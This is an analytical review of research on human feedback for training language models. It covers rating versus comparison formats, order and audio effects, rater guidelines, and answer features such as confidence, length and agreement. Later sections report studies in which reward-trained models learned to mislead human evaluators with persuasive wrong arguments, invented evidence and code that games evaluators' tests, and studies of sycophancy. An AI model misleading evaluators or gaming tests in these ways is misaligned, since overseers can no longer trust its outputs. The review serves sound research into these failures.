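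Whole-number scores easily create ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they rounded the average of three scores, so 5.67 and 6.33 both became 6. If they also rounded when checking ratings against comparisons, some of the ties come from rounding. Ratings produced ties on 40.8% of pairs and comparisons on 30.9%, so the two methods had to conflict on at least 9.9% of pairs, even if everyone's preferences were perfectly stable.

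Agreement between the two formats is still low after allowing for chance. Verdicts drawn at random at these rates would agree 33% of the time, so the observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11, or 0.13 if the true conflict rate was 58%. Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a tie against a winner less than opposite winners, is 0.20. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

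The larger problem is that 13 workers did the ratings and a different 13 did the comparisons, so the conflict between the two includes ordinary disagreement between people. Zhao and colleagues later mistakenly cited the study as evidence about annotators who did both.

In the same study, a fourth worker using the comparison format matched the pooled verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the pooled verdicts from the two formats matched 63.1% of the time, so changing the format lowered agreement no more than changing the worker did. The format may still have some effect, since two pooled verdicts should match more often than a pooled verdict and a single worker's, but the study can't separate that effect from differences between raters.

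Bansal and colleagues also had people score both answers side by side, and these scores conflicted with the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. The two sets of scores used the same scale, yet they conflicted about as often as scores and comparisons did. The written explanations suggest that people sometimes used different criteria when comparing than when scoring. In one case, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. However, different people did the two tasks, which may also explain the difference.

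### Which trained model appears to win

The feedback format might still change which model a developer considers better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements because they had too few human ones. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

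| How people judged | Gain over plain Alpaca, reward model trained on ratings | Gain over plain Alpaca, reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each training format appears to win when people judge in the same format, but the 0.7-point lead under ratings is effectively a draw, because with 553 prompts each win rate has a standard error of up to two points. Ties also count as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the gaps in whichever format has more ties. The results support the narrower conclusion that a six-point difference in one format can vanish in the other. A team that tests a model only in the format used for training may overestimate the improvement.

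### The same raters in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people rate and compare answers, which removed the main flaw of studies that use different people for each format. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, with two people judging each pair. They scored the answers from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they compared the answers in each pair and could choose "none".

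| Measure | Two people, ratings | Two people, comparisons | One person, across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Same verdict, or a tie on either side | 86% | 81% | 88% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Comparisons were hardly more reliable than ratings, although they are considered the easier task. Raters directly contradicted themselves on about 12% of pairs, and most of the other mismatches involved a tie. The weighted kappa between their ratings and comparisons was 0.50, well above the 0.20 in Bansal's data, as expected when the same people do both tasks. Even so, raters agreed with their own verdict in the other format barely more often than they agreed with another rater's verdict in the same format.

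Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. To establish that, they would have needed people to repeat the task in the same format, because inconsistent raters might have matched their own earlier answers only 60% of the time even then. In the painting study, experts who saw some pairs twice made the same choice 78% to 93% of the time, but they were specialists judging within one session or phase of work.

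In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, raters were at least three points apart on 9.8% of items in the rating format and 13% in the comparison format, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this to mean that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. Unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.11, so the item does have some influence. With only two raters per item, a wide gap may also be due to chance, and a second round in the same format could have produced a largely different set.

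Two annotators can rate the same response differently only because one is stricter. A developer who removes "ambiguous" items after a single round of ratings may therefore remove many that annotators would agree on if they compared responses instead.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled all four labels for each pair, two from each format. Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.44 for comparison scores alone to 0.45 for the pool, and they concluded that merging didn't help. But alpha measures the reliability of a single label, and pooling doubles the number of labels per pair. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of the average would rise from 0.61 for two labels to 0.77 for four. The real gain is probably smaller, because the extra labels come from the same two people and repeat their personal tastes, so labels from two more raters might have added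 more.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA collected ratings and comparisons in one sitting. Raters scored two answers, then said which was slightly better, better or much better and gave a written reason. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie, because the team wanted to make raters choose. Ties still appeared when the team pooled the raters' preferences, which averaged about zero on 22% of items. The team left those items out of training.

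The pooled preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This is much higher than the 0.55 Dsouza and Kovatchev found for individuals, but the NVIDIA raters had just written down both scores, and averaging had removed some of the noise. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% had an overall preference. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale.

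The 45.5% is weak evidence of real preferences, because the team again kept only the three most similar judgements of each item, and guessing could then produce a similar figure. If raters who saw no difference picked a winner at random and marked it "slightly better", they would produce an overall preference on 25% of items with three raters, 62.5% with four and 100% with five.

Wang and colleagues ran a better test by evaluating the trained reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

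| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Written reasons and comparisons | 88.1 |

The weighting multiplies the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" judgement moves the scores three times as far as a "slightly better" one. This added 1.2 points, more than the gap between the best ratings model and the best comparison model. Training on both formats scored 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone. Extrapolation, which moves the model's weights further in the direction of the second round of training, added another 0.4. These gains are small for a test of 2,985 items, and the combined model was also trained on more labels. Still, they suggest that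 raters' strength of preference is worth recording and using.

Wang and colleagues found that training a model to write a reason before naming the better answer did not help. That model scored 88.1, while a model of the same type trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. They caution that the dataset was small and the reasons were free-form.

Zhao and colleagues had experts score 150 paintings on five aspects, such as composition and use of colour, and then compare the paintings in pairs after a two-day break. Agreement (kappa) was 0.306 when the scores were converted into verdicts on the same pairs, and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. Familiarity with the paintings may have increased agreement in the second task. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, compared with 7 for the ratings, so a fixed budget would pay for far more raters if they scored paintings instead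 of comparing them.

To combine the formats, the team used comparisons to put the paintings in order and ratings to fix the scale. They chose as anchors a few paintings near levels 2, 3 and 4 on whose scores the experts largely agreed. An Elo system, like the one used for chess players, then raised a painting's score q after each win and lowered it after each loss, while pulling the anchors back towards their rated levels. A final formula converted q to the original scale:

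score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

The team fitted a and b to the anchors. A second method, based on Davidson's treatment of ties, gave scores that differed from the first method's by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 when neither method used anchors. The orders were already almost identical without anchors, so the ratings contributed a common scale. Sharing anchors would bring the two methods closer together even if the anchors were wrong, so their agreement does not validate the scores. A developer needs the scale to judge whether an answer is good enough to use, but needs only the order to choose the better of two answers.

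### Marked passages with reasons

Scores and comparisons don't show which part of an answer is at fault. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose between two answers. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The full task took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the choice alone, presumably because reading two long answers took most of the time.

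Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the answers, then revised each one, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each fix produced a training pair in which the newer version was treated as the preferred one. The team obtained 1,303 such pairs from 277 answers.

Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The model trained on the revisions had an Elo score of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary choices 1465, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. A model trained on only as many revision pairs as there were choices still scored 1620, so the larger number of pairs explains little of the gain.

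Raters had a kappa of 0.47 when choosing between answers but almost no agreement on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that raters did not have to mark every fault, so two raters could mark different passages and each accept the other's marks.

The experiment does not isolate the value of the human marks, because the revision method also gives the model a chance to improve its own answers. The team did not test revisions based on the model's own criticism, a comparison that would show how much of the gain came from the raters. Nobody checked that each step made the answer better. It is also unknown whether the gain would carry over to models much stronger than one with 8 billion parameters.

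## Order, medium and instructions

Two raters judging the same pair of answers on the same scale can reach different verdicts because one of them hears the answers instead of reading them, sees them in the opposite order, or works from guidelines with an extra rule.

### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues compared text and speech under closely matched conditions. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two answers, and left out conversations steered towards values or controversy. A speech program read the answers aloud in a neutral voice. The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States, randomly assigned each to reading or listening, and analysed the 94 who passed an attention check. Everyone read the earlier conversation as text, then read or heard the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number,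 then chose the better answer or called a tie. Each person judged 20 pairs, which gave about nine ratings of every answer in each medium.

| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (ICC) of one rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Median gap between the two scores when the rater named a winner | 34 points | 20 points |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

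Speech ratings were at least as reliable as text ratings, and the difference could be due to chance. But when listeners preferred one response, they scored it above the other by a much smaller margin than readers did. If a developer counted only gaps of 30 points or more as preferences, they would keep more than half of the readers' preferences but fewer than half of the listeners'. The voice may explain part of this difference. In a follow-up with 30 of the prompts, a more expressive voice widened the listeners' average gap from 29 to 37 points, compared with 41 for readers. That voice also spoke faster, so expressiveness may not be the reason.

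Longer answers scored higher with both readers and listeners, but the effect was about 40% stronger for readers. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). Unlike readers, listeners cannot skim or see at a glance which answer is longer.

Both groups worked faster as they went through the 20 pairs, but their average scores did not drift. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people became more efficient without becoming less careful. However, they tested only average scores, which could stay the same even if tired raters scored some answers too high and others too low.

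Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people read or hear GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts suited to a voice assistant. Three people scored each answer from 0 to 2 on six qualities. Listeners gave lower scores than readers for length (1.44 against 1.70), amount of information (1.59 against 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 against 1.84). Most of the low scores for length and information meant that the answer was too long or gave too much information. Scores for helpfulness, relevance and correctness did not differ significantly, but they averaged at least 1.95 in both media, which left almost no room for a difference.

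Broukhim's listeners still gave longer answers higher scores, but this need not contradict the study by Cho and colleagues, which asked directly whether the length was right. A listener can find an answer too long and still think it better than a shorter one.

### Whether speech changes which answer wins

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues counted the answer with the higher average score as the winner. The winner was the same for readers and listeners on 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. Speech may have changed people's preferences, or many pairs may have been so close that any new panel would have chosen differently.

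The comparison had no second panel of readers to show how often two text panels agree, but the reliabilities allow a rough estimate. If readers and listeners had the same underlying preferences, their average scores would correlate at about √(0.738 × 0.806) = 0.77. If the gaps between paired answers were as reliable as the scores and followed a normal distribution, the two panels would pick the same winner 78% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because two answers to the same prompt tend to be closer in quality than answers to different prompts.

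Close pairs explain part of the shortfall. Readers and listeners agreed more often when the researchers counted only pairs with a larger gap in both media. One person's ratings also matched the full panel's winner on 76% to 78% of prompts where an AI model had scored the two answers far apart, but on only 49% to 52% where the AI scores were close.

But noise does not explain everything. A statistical model of the individual ratings fitted significantly better when the effect of speech could differ from prompt to prompt. Across prompts, the effect on the gap between the two answers had a standard deviation of 13 points. On 40 prompts that make sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, the winner changed between media 68% of the time, compared with 35% on the others. Noise alone would not be expected to change the winner between two panels more than half the time, so unless 68%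 is a fluke of a small sample, speech must have reversed some preferences. Listeners had to connect a spoken answer to a conversation they had read, which may have affected how well the answer seemed to follow.

So speech probably does change some preferences, but far fewer than the 47 changed winners suggest.

### The advantage of coming second

Whether they read or listened, Broukhim's raters scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher. That can change which of two nearly equal answers scores higher, but it will rarely matter when one is much better. Memory may play a part, since listeners went back to the first answer after hearing the second in 23% of trials. But readers, who could reread at any time, showed much the same effect.

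Randomising the order of the answers gives each one the advantage equally often, which turns the bias into random error over a whole dataset. It does not correct individual judgements, so a pair with only one rater keeps the error.

Wang and colleagues found a similar lead in HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters preferred the second answer on 41.6% of items and the first on 36.5%. With roughly 9,000 items, this gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The researchers suggest that raters may have favoured the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. To separate these explanations, raters would need to see the same pairs in the opposite order.

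Software developers using a coding tool may instead favour the first option. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed programmers two code completions, one above the other. Pressing tab accepted the top one and shift+tab the bottom one. The team randomised the order and recorded which model was on top, so the share of votes for the top completion would measure the position effect directly. Users took a median of 7 seconds to choose, which Chi and colleagues interpret as a sign that users considered both, though that is not long to read two pieces of code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused the data but kept only votes for the second completion, in case users had accepted the first without looking at the other. This precaution does not show how often that happened.

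There is much less evidence on how left-right position affects people than on how it affects AI judges, whose verdicts can depend heavily on order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and could not declare a tie. They chose the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. A judge choosing at random would do so on half the pairs, so these rates combine position bias with ordinary inconsistency.

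AI judges most often favour the first answer, but the judge in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) favoured the second. It agreed with the human choice 63% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 69% when that answer came second. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position affects AI judges most when the answers are close in quality. These figures can't substitute for measurements on people, because language models process a prompt very differently from how people read a page.

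### Rules that decide a case

Guidelines can move every rater's judgements in the same direction, and developers usually want them to. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer2-Preference rank four qualities: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When two conflict, raters should go by the higher-ranked one.

Suppose a user asks for a short speech built around Einstein's remark that insanity is doing the same thing over and over. Answer A is a lively speech. Answer B points out that there is no good evidence Einstein said this, then offers a duller speech. Many people would choose A. But the guidelines treat a false premise as a matter of correctness, and under them "the response that pushes back on it should be preferred". Since both answers follow the instruction, the choice depends on correctness, and B should be ranked higher.

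One of the published examples compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis, one with numbered stages and bullet points and the other in three short paragraphs. The guidelines rate the first as slightly better because of its style, formatting and additional facts. Under the guidelines, raters "should prefer the shorter answer" when answers are otherwise tied, so a rater who gave no credit for the formatting or extra facts would have had to choose the second.

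A reward model trained on such judgements will score lists higher whether raters liked them or were only following the rule. Those scores are fine if raters are meant to be applying the developer's preferences, but misleading if the developer wants to know what users like.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify raters' written reasons. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned whether an answer matched the user's views or way of writing. The researchers credit their guidelines with keeping raters focused on substance. But raters who know the guidelines tend to give reasons that fit them, so other factors may have influenced their judgements without their mentioning or noticing it. To measure the guidelines' effect, the team would have needed another group to judge the same pairs without the guidelines.

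### Teaching raters how to judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran controlled experiments on instructions, though with a simple game. A vehicle on a grid loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these values, then compared short stretches of two routes.

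There are at least two sensible ways to compare the stretches. One is to add up the points earned in each, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to judge how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available, which they call regret. A route that collects coins while heading away from the goal can be better by partial return but worse by regret. Training assumes that people judge in one particular way, so the researchers tried to get participants to judge that way.

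| What the researchers changed | People per group | Judging by points | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant totals beside each route | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Trained participants, then tested them on the same game | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Trained participants, then tested them on a different game | 10 | Significant shift | No shift |
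| Reworded the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way. In a version of the game with random jumps, another question moved people significantly towards a way of judging that the researchers had not intended.

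Training people did not always improve the final model. When the researchers fitted a reward function to the judgements, most of the changes led to better play, but teaching people to count points led to comparatively poor play when training and testing used the same game. The statistical tests compare individual judgements, although each of the ten trained participants supplied about 50 of them. A few unusual people could therefore have a large influence, which makes the results less certain than they appear.

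Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are cautious about applying this to language models. Most language-model training treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the two ways of judging. The difference could return in longer conversations. For example, a tutor who asks a useful question may have made a better decision than one who gives the solution at once, even if giving the solution does well on the immediate outcome. In the game, the researchers knew the true value of every move, so they could check whether training raters made their judgements more accurate. Nobody has those values for a conversation, so it would be harder to tell whether the training had clarified raters' preferences or replaced them.

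### Beliefs about the model

A rater might also choose an answer because of what they think the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The participants knew their choices were meant to improve the car.

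The analysis covered 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about two thirds of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

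The team analysed only choices that participants made with extreme confidence. This could distort the comparison, because the videos may have changed which choices people felt confident about. The crashes may also have made people think more about safety in general, without changing their beliefs about this car. Showing a different car crashing would help distinguish this effect from a change in beliefs about the car itself.

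Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should take the model's real limits into account, since a car that cannot follow a risky route accurately should not be taught to take it. Their simulations partly support this. When an agent on a grid with cliffs moved at random half the time, preferences that allowed for the random moves produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for preferences that assumed a flawless agent. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming a flawless agent worked better, with an average return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

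The same thing could happen with text. A rater who doubts a model's medical knowledge might prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor, even when the other answer is correct. The driving study does not show how often this happens. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other experiments in which people changed their judgements because they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own view to teach it a norm.

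### Labels suggested by AI

Showing raters a suggested answer has the largest effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations about health and vaccines. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

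Without suggestions, the labels that at least three of the five people chose had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels appeared. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They failed checks of basic understanding no more often than people without suggestions, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the higher overlap.

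The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided raters found 4 quotations in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while raters who saw the suggestions as text found 19. GPT-4 also seemed more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the labels it had influenced. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. A developer who checks an AI judge against people who have already seen its verdicts would risk overestimating its accuracy in the same way.

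Some of the shift toward the suggestions may have been improvement, because a suggestion can point out a theme that a rater missed. Giving raters deliberately wrong suggestions would show how much of the shift was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. The effect may also be larger or smaller when people compare two chatbot answers. Choosing from 20 possible labels is demanding, and suggestions help raters search through them, but someone comparing two answers already has both options on the screen.

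## Answer features that win approval without being better

When a task is hard, raters can use easily visible features of an answer as a shortcut, just as they can use suggested labels. A rater with two minutes to judge an answer about kidney disease probably can't tell whether it is accurate, but can see that it is long, neatly laid out, confident and in line with what they already believed.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this using the lens model, a long-standing idea in the psychology of judgement. A judge cannot observe a quality such as accuracy directly, so they infer it from cues they can observe, which may be good or bad guides to it.

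### A test for telling a bias from a taste

The extra credit that a rater gives an answer for some feature can be written as a sum:

credit = liking for the feature itself + (value of the hidden quality × change in belief about it)

Suppose a rater scores correct answers 40 points higher than incorrect ones, and believes that a confident answer is 20 percentage points more likely to be correct than a hesitant one. That belief adds 8 points (40 × 0.20) to a confident answer's score. The rater also finds confident prose more pleasant to read, which adds another 3 points, for a total of 11 extra points.

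Now suppose someone tells the rater which answers are correct. The 8 points disappear, because the rater no longer needs to guess, and the 3 points remain. So a useful test is whether the rater would still reward the feature if told the facts it hides. If so, the rater likes the feature itself. If not, the rater was using it as a proxy for something else, and the developer should find out whether that proxy is reliable.

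If confident answers are correct 20 points more often, the 8 points are a reasonable guess that will sometimes be wrong. If they are no more accurate than hesitant ones, the 8 points are a bias. Training can also turn the reasonable guess into a bias. Once a reward model gives points for confidence, the policy can learn to sound confident about everything, and confidence then no longer predicts accuracy.

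A rater might also know that an answer is false and still prefer it because it agrees with them. By this test, that preference is a taste, but a developer who wants an honest model does not have to satisfy it.

The main studies of these features run the test indirectly, usually by comparing raters' verdicts with facts that the raters did not have or did not look up. Four of them date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so their exact figures are out of date, though people's habits of judgement have probably changed less.

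### Confident answers and factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident answers sounded. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to write cautiously, authoritatively, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of those answers themselves.

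| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every answer the crowdworkers marked as wrong did contain an error, they caught more than half of the cautious answers with errors but only about one in eleven of the confident ones. The guidelines asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence per pair of answers, so many may not have. A confident tone may also have made checking seem less necessary.

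The researchers call their own labels "expert", but they knew what they were looking for. They also checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the figures of 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly 14 and 6 faulty answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions changed content as well as tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Still, the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in confident answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found no such drop.

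Complex language did not mislead crowdworkers in the same way. They found errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones. The researchers also found errors less often in complex answers (18.6%) than in simple ones (25.0%).

Raters who dislike an answer in general can also judge it less accurate. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The raters had been asked to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but they marked these answers as less factual as well as irrelevant.

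Drawing attention to errors may help. When people went through a checklist of errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked the errors more closely than scores from people who had not seen the list. Part of this difference could arise because someone who dislikes an answer may both mark more errors and give it a lower score.

### Agreement and persuasion

People may also reward answers for agreeing with them, which encourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They used these features to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen.

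The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

The crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves, so the views in question were usually their own. But agreement and accuracy are hard to separate here, because a correct answer will agree with a user who is right. The analysis controls for truthfulness, but only as judged by GPT-4.

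In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as "heat and temperature are the same thing" and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". They sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. A model then wrote a persuasive defence of each misconception and a correction that explained the mistake.

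The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. It scored the false answer above a bare "I don't think that's right" in 95% of cases, though this is partly because a bare denial is unhelpful. Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of full answers and tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

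The crowdworker results are better evidence about persuasion than about sycophancy. The raters were not the people who supposedly held the misconceptions, so they had no particular reason to favor answers that agreed with them. They were also not allowed to look anything up. The false answers came from a model instructed to deceive, and each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. A fairer test of sycophancy would be to recruit people who believe the misconception and check whether they still prefer the false answer after learning the truth.

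The difficulty scale is also uneven. Claude 2 gave 76% of the statements less than a 1% chance of being true, so nearly all the less clearly false ones must fall in the top two difficulty levels. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be correct.

### Approval that rises without correctness

If raters reward persuasive mistakes, training on their judgements could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs.

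The researchers trained the story model with two reward models. One had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that human evaluators wrote. Then 35 experienced readers judged the story answers, taking at most three minutes on each, and 10 students judged the programs, taking at most ten minutes on each.

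| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained story model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

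However, a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll), examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question.

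Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the evidence.

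Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in an earlier study had also lacked it. They reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that Wen's paper never mentions that the reward model lacked the story. They found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they did not retrain the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation. They do not dispute that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people.

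The human results still show that readers given three minutes often accept a well-argued wrong answer. But the training rewarded persuasion in a setting where neither the policy nor the reward model could usually determine the correct answer, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. A reward model that can check an answer against its source can reward the policy for being correct as well as convincing.

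### From a slight preference for length to much longer answers

Length is easy for both raters and reward models to detect. In the WebGPT data, in which people compared long answers to general questions, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a language model. The language model's average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

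To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band. The reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. This share was 53% in a dataset of technical questions labelled by upvotes and 27% in a dataset of artificial preferences.

A 55.7% preference for longer answers can have such a large effect because the reward model learned little else. It predicted 61.5% of the WebGPT choices, but only 52.6% after Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. Optimisation then magnifies the preference. If the scores reflected only this preference, they would favour a longer answer over a shorter one by odds of 1.26 to 1. With β at 0.1, the best policy would raise the odds to about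 10 to 1 for two answers that were equally likely before optimisation.

The team also trained a model with a reward based only on length. Judged by OpenAI models imitating human raters, it beat the original model on 56% of the WebGPT prompts, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may favour length too, but taking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer on average than the length-trained model's. Training for length must have changed something else about the model's answers that raised its win rate.

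Human raters do not always prefer longer answers. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the technical data by length, the trained model gave shorter answers than the original model, and the simulated raters preferred these to answers from ordinary RLHF.

### What people say they want and what they reward

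In an October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues measured what human raters reward across a much wider range of features. They reanalysed PRISM, whose participants had said, before rating any answers, how important various attributes of an AI model's answers were to them. The analysis covers 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 opening answers, all from late 2023.

The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer. They chose seven to match attributes in the survey and five to capture attributes it had not asked about. They compared answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

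| Attribute in the survey | Average importance (0 to 100) | Feature measured in the text | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Density of numbers and capitalised words | −0.51 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | No broken-off or repeated text | 1.58 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Warnings and caveats | 0.05 |
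| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.65 |
| Creative | 69.8 | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.83 |
| Not asked | | Length | 5.56 |
| Not asked | | Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Not asked | | Positive tone | 0.19 |
| Not asked | | Praise or validation of the user | 0.09 |
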